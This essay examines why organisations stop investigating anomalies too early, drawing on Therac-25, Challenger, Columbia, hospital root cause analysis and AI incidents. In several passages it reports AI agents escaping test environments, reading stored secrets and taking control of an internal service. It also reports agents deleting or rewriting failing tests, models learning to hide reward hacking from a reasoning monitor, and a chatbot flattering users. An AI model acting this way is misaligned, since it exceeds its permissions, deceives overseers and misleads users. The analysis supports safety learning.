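Even when an inquiry removes a fault before anyone is hurt, colleagues see only that the launch was late. In the example, 99 out of 100 inquiries find nothing serious and one prevents a disaster. A manager who approves all 100 will look wasteful for years, although she saves $5 for every dollar she spends.

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman had spent a decade on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to learn why useful improvement methods so often fail to take hold.

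Repenning and Sterman describe a "capability trap" that begins when output falls short. Output depends on both how long people work and how well the process runs, so managers can press people to work harder or give them time to remove the causes of defects. Pressure raises output at once. When staff have no more hours to give, they cut maintenance, training and documentation, and output rises again because the process doesn't deteriorate immediately. When it does, months later, breakdowns multiply, managers apply more pressure, and staff have even less time to find causes.

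Managers inside the trap have trouble seeing it. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, pressure yields six extra hours of work per person each week. Two of those hours come from extra effort and four from time that workers quietly take from improvement and training. A manager who sees only the total will overestimate the benefit of pressure by a factor of three and use more of it next time.

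A manager at an electronics plant said that staff might not discover a quality problem until they had made a pile of defective parts, and by then they were too far behind schedule to find out why it had happened. An incident team can get stuck in the same way when it closes a fault without explaining it, because the fault returns as a new alert and takes up time the team could have spent finding the cause.

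Over time the trap also affects who runs the company. Organisations that depend on rescues promote the rescuers, who then favour people like themselves. One project leader credited their own advancement to delivering programmes under duress. Development engineers at another firm had the motto "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution". Under that rule, managers hear of an anomaly only after someone has explained it, so anyone who wants to report one has a reason to find an explanation quickly.

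Some organisations have escaped this pattern by investing in prevention. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a programme to prevent breakdowns, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team there spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop butane being burned wastefully, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years. At the chemical company Du Pont, plants that adopted a similar programme cut direct maintenance costs by 20% on average, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants.

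Repenning and Sterman chose these cases because they were successes, and some of the figures come from people who worked on the programmes, so the typical gain is probably smaller. The Lima refinery could also show that its programme was followed by fewer failures, with pump failures falling from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. Serious AI incidents are too rare for a developer to show that it has prevented one, so credit for prevention is likely to be even scarcer in AI.

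There are hints of the same trap at OpenAI. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article republished by DT Next, describes how Patrick Wardle of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' chat logs on a compromised device. His report stalled in the official programme until he contacted friends at the company and its security chief directly. Employees said OpenAI was reviewing its models' past behaviour while outside warnings about open flaws kept arriving. This fits a team with no time left for prevention, but a badly organised inbox would look much the same from outside.

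### Competition between AI developers

The cost of waiting also depends on what rivals do. Suppose delaying the launch would send $4 million of sales to a competitor. The inquiry would then cost the firm $5 million instead of $1 million. The cost to society would hardly change, because the competitor would gain what the firm loses and customers would still get a similar product. Competition therefore makes a firm overestimate the cost of careful work, when it already underestimates the benefit because some of the harm falls on outsiders. Even if a court could make this firm pay for all the damage, the firm would only break even by continuing the inquiry.

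A firm that bore 30% of the damage would save $1.5 million on average by continuing to investigate. That is enough to justify investigating if its rival also holds back, but not if the rival launches and takes the $4 million. The rival has the same choice. Each gains by launching whatever the other does, so both launch, although both would be better off if both investigated. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI development as a whole.

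In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement saying that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement is about the pace of the whole field and doesn't mention individual investigations. But the signatories work under this pressure, and it seems unlikely to ease when the reason for a delay is one unexplained test result.

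Blaming rivals can also be convenient. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical 2026 newsletter article by Tech Trenches, objects that a company will never have to keep a pledge to slow down only if every other leading developer verifiably does the same. The writer admits that this doesn't prove bad intent. Competition doesn't always stop a company from pausing alone, since OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. But that break-in was a public disaster, and launching as usual would have done the company much more harm than before.

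Investors can lose money both from safety failures and from the safeguards meant to prevent them. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said a safety failure could lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security spending, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. It also advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases. Shareholders will notice a missed launch within months, but they may never notice harm to people who aren't customers and don't sue.

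### How strong the evidence of release pressure is

Most of the evidence that schedules take priority over caution comes from OpenAI, where executives responded to a request for better monitoring by pointing to the release date. David Robinson, a safety employee who left in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years, helped to draft the company's preparedness framework. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next". Robinson wants AI developers to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning.

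Robinson mainly criticises "iterative deployment", which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes as releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. The practice is useful because real use exposes faults that no test would find, and it does little harm as long as the first failure is small and reversible. Robinson objects that more powerful systems may fail in ways that are serious or can't be reversed.

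The best-known account from 2025 is more ambiguous. According to The Vanguard's *Balancing Act*, the engineer Calvin French-Owen wrote after leaving OpenAI that a small team had built the coding agent Codex in a seven-week "mad-dash sprint", and that the company had tripled its staff to more than 3,000 within a year. But a team can build a product quickly without skipping tests, and French-Owen also wrote that a significant number of employees worked on safety. Neither he nor Robinson says how many days a model spent in testing before and after the pressure grew, so their accounts are good evidence that people felt hurried but weaker evidence that tests got shorter.

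OpenAI responds, according to People Matters, that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In late September 2026 it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, which shows that it does not always put the schedule first. But the decision came two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, when another failure would have harmed OpenAI far more than it would have in June.

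DT Next reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. Kokotajlo told the reporters that OpenAI's security and training practices seemed especially bad, but that its competitors' were not much better. Shared competitive pressure could explain why all four companies had the same kind of accident, but so could their technology, since they train similar agents and test them in similar ways.

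### The case for speed

Responders can't wait for a diagnosis before containing an incident. While OpenAI's responders were still tracing the alert of 19 July, agents were reading hundreds of stored secrets, and every hour spent on causes before stopping the runs would have made the exposure worse. Similarly, when a factory line that serves an important customer breaks down, Repenning and Sterman expect a sensible manager to get it running and push for overtime until the shipment is out. But it is a mistake never to go back and investigate the cause.

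Most alerts are also likely to be harmless. At p = 2%, 98 out of 100 involve nothing serious. A company that received 1,000 alerts a month and spent $1 million investigating each would need $1 billion a month, and it would soon run out of investigators. Most alerts warrant an hour's look and a plausible explanation. Treating every alert as an emergency also teaches staff to stop taking alerts seriously.

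Long inquiries can reduce safety as well as revenue. While tests such as ExploitGym are paused, OpenAI knows less about what its newest model can do and which safeguards it needs. An alignment researcher who spends a month on one puzzle has less time for others. If a company has more anomalies than investigators, it should start with those where p × q × L is largest relative to c, and it will have to leave some real puzzles unsolved.

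According to Axios, developers and policymakers in the United States also argue that a country that slows down alone could lose its lead to China. This argument concerns long halts to AI development and has little force against spending a week or two on one anomaly. A company whose position is too fragile to withstand that delay couldn't withstand a serious accident either.

### When it is right to stop

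By the same formula, investigators are sometimes right to close a case. If the first round of work, with its even chance of finding a fault, finds nothing, the chance that there is a serious fault falls from 2% to about 1%. A second round would save about $2.5 million on average and cost $1 million, so it is still worth doing. If that round also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and a third round would save about $1.3 million. After a third failure, a fourth round would save only about $640,000, less than it costs. Investigators acting for everyone affected should therefore stop after three rounds, with a chance of roughly one in 400 that they have missed something serious, whereas the firm that bears a tenth of the loss would not have paid for the first round.

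In practice, later rounds of investigation are usually less productive because investigators try the most promising ideas first, and this favours stopping somewhat sooner. Stopping is also right when the worst outcome is minor, when the evidence is gone and nobody can reproduce the behaviour, or when the company retires the system for good and has no reason to think other systems share the fault. Investigators can stop for any of these reasons without claiming to have found the cause. Stopping the inquiry is a separate decision from switching the system back on, because stopping risks much less while the system is off.

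OpenAI's restart on 7 July met none of these conditions. Agents had already taken administrator control of an internal service, so the chance of a serious fault was far above 2%. Further investigation had a good chance of success, because colleagues had traced the agents' message board only ten days earlier, and it would have meant a longer pause in one set of tests. Even the manager with the launch target probably had enough reason for suspicion by then to keep investigating, provided that someone had told her about the message board.

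## Where investigations stop, and why they stop early

Few investigators work out whether further investigation is worth the effort. Most follow an unwritten rule and stop when they reach a cause that seems good enough. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes how this went wrong at a large hospital. A surgical team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation, noticed soon afterwards and repeated the operation safely. Investigators found that an assistant had brought a wrong lens into the room alongside the right one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, trained its staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later another patient there received the wrong lens, which the surgeon had selected.

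The first investigation's findings were true, but they didn't explain how a trained person could pick up the wrong lens without anyone noticing. A surgeon could make that mistake as easily as an assistant.

### Familiar, fixable and acceptable causes

People find it unpleasant not to know why something happened, and almost any explanation brings relief. *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, the first chapter of Erik Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle*, applies Nietzsche's remark that "any explanation is better than none" to accident investigators. The chapter argues that investigators tend to stop at the first interpretation that puts the unknown into familiar terms. Which terms are familiar depends on the investigator's job. When an AI agent breaks out of a test, a security engineer will readily see a software flaw, and an alignment researcher will readily see a badly trained model.

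Investigators also work from an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, which they often take from a manual without noticing. If the manual describes an accident as a chain of events, they will look for the broken link and probably find one. Reiman and Rollenhagen, two safety researchers, cite Hollnagel's phrase for this, "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that people are rarely aware of the models they use, and that these models are usually based on simple cause and effect.

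A second phrase, "what you find is what you fix", describes how each cause in the report becomes something to repair. The available fixes probably also influence which causes are found, because an investigator who has to end with recommendations will prefer causes that come with a remedy. It is easier to recommend a poster about a missing double check than to find a remedy for a badly designed operating schedule.

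The cause must also be acceptable to the people who receive the report. Peerally and colleagues write that teams may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out whatever the organisation considers beyond its remit or means. Investigators may also leave out things they discussed among themselves, because they have to keep working with the people involved, some of whom outrank them.

Stopping at a fixable cause is often sensible, since no recommendation can eliminate human forgetfulness. It becomes a problem when the report presents that cause as the full explanation, because readers then have no reason to expect the failure to happen again.

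### Root cause analysis in hospitals

Root cause analysis is a family of methods for tracing an event back to one or more underlying causes and proposing corrective actions. Healthcare adopted it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In one popular version, the "five whys", the investigator asks why the event happened, then why that answer was so, and continues for about five rounds. In the lens case, the first answer might be that the assistant brought the wrong lens, or that the double check failed. Both are true, but each leads to different questions and a different "root". *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) notes that the World Health Organization and England's National Health Service both promote the technique, although its popularity doesn't come from evidence that it works.

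There is also little evidence that root cause analysis in general is effective, as *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from a US government health agency, acknowledges. Peerally and colleagues explain why the results might disappoint. Some countries set a deadline, 60 days in the UK and 45 in the US, and a team working towards it can come to treat finishing the report as the goal. Hospitals usually rely on local staff instead of professional accident investigators. These teams tend to recommend weak remedies such as reminders instead of changes to badly designed equipment. Hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the recommended actions, depending on the estimate.

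This doesn't prove that hospitals would be safer without root cause analysis. Peerally and colleagues call it promising and want trained investigators to compare many incidents. In the lens case, a reader could see the weakness of the first explanation only by comparing the report with that of a second incident.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a radiation therapy machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong, and a turntable had to move a target and a filter into its path to make it safe for the patient. Earlier machines had independent hardware to block the beam if something was out of place, but AECL left most of this protection to software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the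 Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The second overdose took place in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine stopped after five seconds and indicated that it had delivered no dose. Because the machine often stopped for no serious reason, it was standard practice to press the key to proceed. The operator did so and carried on until the machine had paused five times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 for a normal single dose.

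AECL could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected one of the three small switches that told the computer where the turntable was. When they simulated the errors they had assumed, they found real weaknesses, including that one faulty switch could give the computer an ambiguous position. They corrected these and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). Yet AECL also told the US Food and Drug Administration that it was not certain of the exact cause, and its tests of the switch were inconclusive. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause.

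A switch was an easy cause to settle on because AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left remaining software errors out of its calculations, so engineers who trusted it had little reason to suspect the program. An outside consultant hired by the clinic was less concerned with which part had failed, and recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for the same device, and also wanted a malfunction to end the treatment so that operators could not continue. AECL did not install the device at that stage, but it reduced the number of times an operator could resume treatment after a malfunction from five to three.

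The safety claim then hindered the next investigation. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns after treatment on a machine with the new switches. The staff even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL replied to their letter with two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused the burns, and wrote that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff recorded the cause as unknown, and the hospital's physicist later explained that the claimed improvement in safety had kept them from believing the machine had malfunctioned.

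In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, corrected it to "e" for electron and started the beam. The machine displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. She pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hurt the patient a second time. He later died. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction and suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm found none. The hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine gave another man a fatal overdose.

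This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, stopped using the machine and worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had typed. They found that if she corrected the entry quickly enough, the turntable moved to the new setting while the beam kept the old one. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager told them to type faster.

The tests that failed to reproduce the fault were weak evidence of safety. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. If a fault occurs at random in an average of one in 500 treatments, 500 test runs after a useless repair would still have about a 37% chance of showing no fault. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 1,500 runs. Once Hager could produce the fault at will, a few runs could show whether a repair had worked.

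But knowing one fault did not make the machine safe. *Software Can Kill*, from the University of Washington, reports that another patient in Yakima suffered an overdose in January 1987 and later died of complications. The planned dose was 86 rads. A different software error caused the overdose. In February AECL finally announced a hardware circuit that would cut off a dangerous beam after one pulse. The changes also included the independent turntable check that the consultant had recommended 17 months earlier.

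Leveson and Turner object that most previous accounts of the Therac-25 radiation therapy accidents "blamed them on a software error and stopped there". An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error that killed the patients in Tyler, but its hardware prevented the beam from turning on. The software error therefore only partly explains the deaths, which also happened because the Therac-25 lacked that hardware protection.

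### Workarounds, near misses and hindsight

On the Therac-20, the error blew fuses. At a teaching centre in Chicago, this had happened ever since the centre acquired the machine, and it could happen three times a week when a new class of students started. Each blown fuse was a near miss, but the people who replaced the fuses must have seen them as a nuisance. The centre's physicist traced the blown fuses to the software only after he heard about the accidents in Texas.

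In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses and interviews with 12 nurses. The observations took place at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for good nursing. According to Psych Safety's summary, they recorded 194 failures, 86% of which were problems such as missing supplies or broken equipment rather than staff errors. In what they call first-order problem solving, a nurse finds the missing item and gets on with the job. In second-order problem solving, the nurse also tackles the cause, or at least tells somebody who could.

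PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies* reports from this line of research that 93% of nurses took the quick fix. The other 7% only passed the problem on, and there was just one instance in which the hospital changed the system to make a recurrence less likely. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that nurses needed all their time to give each patient proper care, so "there's nothing left over". The most experienced nurses, who knew the most about the failures, were especially good at quick fixes, which hid the failures from the hospital.

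Near misses can make people more confident when they should be more worried. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged a space mission manager whose decisions were always the same but whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and better than the one whose mission failed. When an organisation repeatedly reacts this way, it gradually accepts a known departure from expectations because nothing bad has happened yet, a process called normalisation of deviance.

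After an accident, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told that the British won put the chance of a British victory at more than half, compared with about one in three among those who did not know the result. An investigator with the same bias may conclude that somebody should have seen the accident coming, and stop investigating. Reiman and Rollenhagen add that hindsight lets an organisation explain an accident in a way that fits its existing ideas about safety, so even a disaster may not change those ideas.

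### Patches and labels in AI

Like AECL's new switches, OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July 2026 fixed a real weakness but left the failure unexplained. When a developer blocks a route and the alarms stop, the agents may just not have found the next route yet, but it is tempting to treat the lack of alarms as confirmation of the diagnosis.

Retraining a model can mislead investigators in the same way. Suppose a coding agent deletes tests that its program fails. The developer penalises deletion and the agent stops, but the developer still doesn't know why it deleted them. If training rewarded a test report with no failures, however the agent obtained it, the agent may now rewrite the tests so that they always pass.

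The repair can even destroy evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and others on "reward hacking", which means scoring well without doing the intended task. When developers penalised models for reasoning about reward hacking, the models could learn to hide it. A monitor that read their reasoning would then show an apparent improvement. This is worse than AECL's position after Hamilton, because the switch repairs didn't cause the machine to hide its faults.

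Investigators can stop too early once they have labelled a behaviour "reward hacking". In a play by Molière, a student doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Saying that an agent cheated because of reward hacking can explain almost as little, since the term means little more than that kind of cheating. It becomes a diagnosis when investigators can name the training tasks that rewarded the behaviour, state which conditions bring it out, and predict what will happen if they change those conditions.

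The label is still useful because it directs engineers to how tasks are scored and lets them group similar cases, which is what Peerally and colleagues want hospitals to do. Doctors also name many syndromes long before they understand them, but they keep looking for the cause. A software team usually stops investigating once it has written the name in the "root cause" box. Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that the AI industry can become obsessed with isolated factors and technical fixes.

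### Three faults behind one complaint

The decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August 2025 was a good test of an organisation's rule for when to stop investigating, because there were three faults and an engineer who found any one of them had a true but incomplete explanation. Anthropic later gave the dates and effects of the faults.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
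| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers, at first for 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model | From 4 September |
| A wrong setting on one type of chip | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| The bug that an old workaround had hidden | 25–26 August | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

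The first fault attracted little attention until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made it much worse. In the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the routine change. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the next ones were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated problems that week while others noticed nothing.

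An engineer looking for a single cause might have rejected a correct explanation because it did not fit all the reports. The misdirected requests could not explain the Thai characters, and the chip setting could not explain complaints from early August. Anthropic's standard tests did not help much, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task.

Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault. On its status page three days earlier, it had listed two issues as resolved but said it was still investigating, including complaints about another model, Opus 4.1. The continued investigation found that one of the "resolved" bugs also affected Opus 3. Anthropic could not reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, and acknowledged in the postmortem that this was a precaution.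 AECL had also made repairs without being sure of the cause, but it advertised them to hospitals as a vast gain in safety.

Anthropic had strong reasons to keep investigating. Paying customers were experiencing the problem every day and would have quickly noticed a false explanation. The company also needed to convince some of them that it was not deliberately weakening its models to save capacity, which it denied doing. Customers don't see an agent's odd behaviour in an internal test, so the same company might well stop investigating sooner.

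Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the next spring's complaints about the company's coding tool to three changes in the product around the model, so the earlier remedies may have worked for the faults they were meant to catch. One of the three changes was a deliberate decision, which engineers would have missed if they had searched only for broken code. LeadDev reports that on 4 March Anthropic reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning to make it respond faster, and later called the decision a mistake.

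### Blameless postmortems

Many software companies write blameless postmortems. Investigators assume that everyone involved acted in good faith on the information they had, and ask what in the tools, procedures and instructions made the failure possible. The company promises not to punish people for what they disclose.

The main argument for not punishing people who admit mistakes is practical, since the people closest to a failure often hold the evidence. Hager could reproduce the Therac-25's fault because the operator told him exactly what she had typed, including her own slip. If she had feared for her job, she might have left out the slip, which was essential to reproducing the fault.

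The evidence for blameless postmortems is mostly indirect. Peerally and colleagues note that fear discourages hospital staff from reporting incidents, and PSQH warns that people who report small failures risk looking like complainers. This supports the idea that blame hides information. But a company does not remove the fear just by calling its postmortems blameless. Hospitals have promoted a "no-blame" culture while their staff could see disciplinary, civil and criminal proceedings continuing. Peerally and colleagues think this contradiction causes confusion and distress.

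Critics can also object that blamelessness protects the people in charge. A postmortem may describe an on-call engineer's mistake as a confusing alert, which is usually fair. But if it describes an executive's refusal to pay for monitoring as "insufficient monitoring", it leaves no record of the decision, and the next executive can make it again. Peerally and colleagues point out that investigators in other high-risk industries don't set out to assign blame, but people can still be held responsible. They want one body to investigate in order to learn and others, such as professional regulators and courts, to deal with culpability, with clear rules for when the investigators should refer a case to them.

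A postmortem can describe a decision without condemning the person who made it. Anthropic's account of its coding tool includes the choice to reduce reasoning and the reason for it, so other teams can recognise the same trade-off. OpenAI could have explained the 27 June advice similarly, by stating what the on-call staff believed would be lost by a delay and who had the authority to stop the run, without naming anyone.

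## When a worry must be proved before anyone acts

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff could see that agents were misusing a shared service, but they let the test run because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. They could have stopped it on the same evidence, since nobody had shown that it was safe either. The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Work continues until the worried person shows danger if the burden is on them, whereas putting it on the project means work stops until its managers show safety.

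Suppose that 2% of odd readings from a machine come from a serious fault. An engineer then finds a clue that is ten times as likely to appear with a fault as without one, which raises the chance of a fault to about 17%. A manager who wants proof of danger, say a chance above 50%, will keep the machine running, while one who wants proof of safety, say a chance below 1%, will switch it off, even though both have understood the clue correctly. When the chance of a fault is between 1% and 50%, the decision depends on which proof the manager wants, and many unexplained anomalies start in that range.

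The rule also determines who has to find more evidence. Finding it takes time, money and access, which a project's managers usually have and a worried engineer often doesn't.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would drop to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. The forecast for the launch the next morning was 26°F. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between each booster's segments. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers had afterwards found black soot between the two rings of a joint on each booster, a sign that gas had got past the first ring.

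Thiokol's engineers presented their worries to NASA by telephone that evening. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that rubber hardens in the cold, and said that sealing a joint with hardened rubber was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

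The evidence had gaps. Someone on the line pointed out that another flight had leaked soot at 75°F, which suggested cold might not be the cause. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he couldn't, and said he had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials later said they had not accepted the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together".

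Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. In Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, the senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, quietly asked the other managers whether anyone else favoured launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. A booster joint leaked the next morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

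Thiokol opposed the launch at nine o'clock and supported it at eleven, with almost the same data. In between, the burden of proof had moved. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He realised this only several days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them had held. The engineers feared a higher chance of failure, and even a complete set of test results would have given them only a better estimate of that chance.

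Mulloy thought Thiokol was creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April under it. It is reasonable to want good evidence for a permanent rule. But the engineers needed only one postponement, and Florida afternoons are usually warmer than 53°F even in January.

The motor may also have already had a temperature limit. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood that the company had qualified it only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a huge mass of propellant would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold. A written limit should have put the burden of proof on NASA, but it couldn't once Mulloy had interpreted it this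 way.

### How a deviation becomes normal

Mulloy could treat 24 flights as evidence of safety because NASA had gradually stopped seeing O-ring damage as a warning. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, made this process famous as the normalisation of deviance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which draws on her work, describes how it happened.

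The designers had not expected the joints to seal poorly. When engineers first found an eroded O-ring, they concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and NASA kept flying. After that, engineers took further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. When the shuttle returned safely with worse damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable. In the month before Challenger's last launch, NASA closed the problem in its reporting system. The Board wrote, "Engineers understood what was happening, but they never understood why," a summary that would also fit many of the AI cases.

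Each safe return also made it harder for the next person to object, even though 24 successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every launch had carried a 3% risk of disaster, NASA would still have had almost an even chance of completing all 24 safely.

In Vaughan's account, NASA's managers made decisions that each looked reasonable in light of the one before, without breaking their own rules or knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. The Board agrees on this point and rejects Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent.

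Critics of this reading mainly object that it blames culture for an exercise of power, and so excuses the people who made the decision. The testimony partly supports the critics. Boisjoly and Thompson had not come to see leaking joints as normal, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. The two engineers lost the argument to managers who outranked them and whose customer, NASA, was unhappy, although Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. Normalisation can explain why Mulloy found a 53°F limit unreasonable, but it is less helpful in explaining why Mason wanted Lund to stop thinking as an engineer. The Board itself holds that individuals remain accountable, but also that NASA could not solve its problems by replacing them.

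### Columbia and the pictures nobody "required"

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests by 21 January for outside help in photographing the wing in orbit. The requests reached three different managers, two of whom contacted the Defense Department. The military began to prepare on the morning of 22 January, but NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes.

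Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had called several colleagues to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. None of them did. She didn't ask the engineers analysing the strike, who were the ones who wanted the pictures. They learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need", and when the Board later asked them what this meant, most shrugged. They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they couldn't justify them without already knowing. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he didn't send it because he didn't want to bypass his superiors.

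Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer model called Crater, which Boeing had calibrated with pieces of debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-shield tiles, but the engineers discounted this result because the model usually overestimated damage. On 24 January they reported that they had found no danger to the flight but that their analysis was very uncertain. A manager then summarised the analysis for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but nobody asked a technical question about it, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

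Managers accepted much weaker evidence that the shuttle was safe. Before the engineers had finished their analysis, a tile expert assured managers that any damage would be a matter for maintenance after landing. The foam had in fact hit the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, and he was not an expert on those. Ham was more critical of NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after foam came off on an earlier mission. "Rationale was lousy then and still is", she wrote to her boss. But the Board concluded that she was thinking mainly of the next launch, which NASA would have to postpone if those reasons didn't hold up.

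Columbia broke apart on 1 February as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. Ham had argued that the crew couldn't do anything about the damage even if pictures showed it, and nobody had asked her to prove that a rescue was impossible. At the Board's request, NASA later studied this and found that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have been able to rescue the crew, but only if managers had known of the damage before the seventh day of the flight. They cancelled the pictures on the seventh day, when it may already have been too late, but the first request had come on the second day.

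### A chatbot that "felt" slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well on the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. But some of the experts who had talked to the updated model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them, so the experts had no test score to support their concern.

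OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained about absurd flattery, and the company also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to withdraw the update on Monday.

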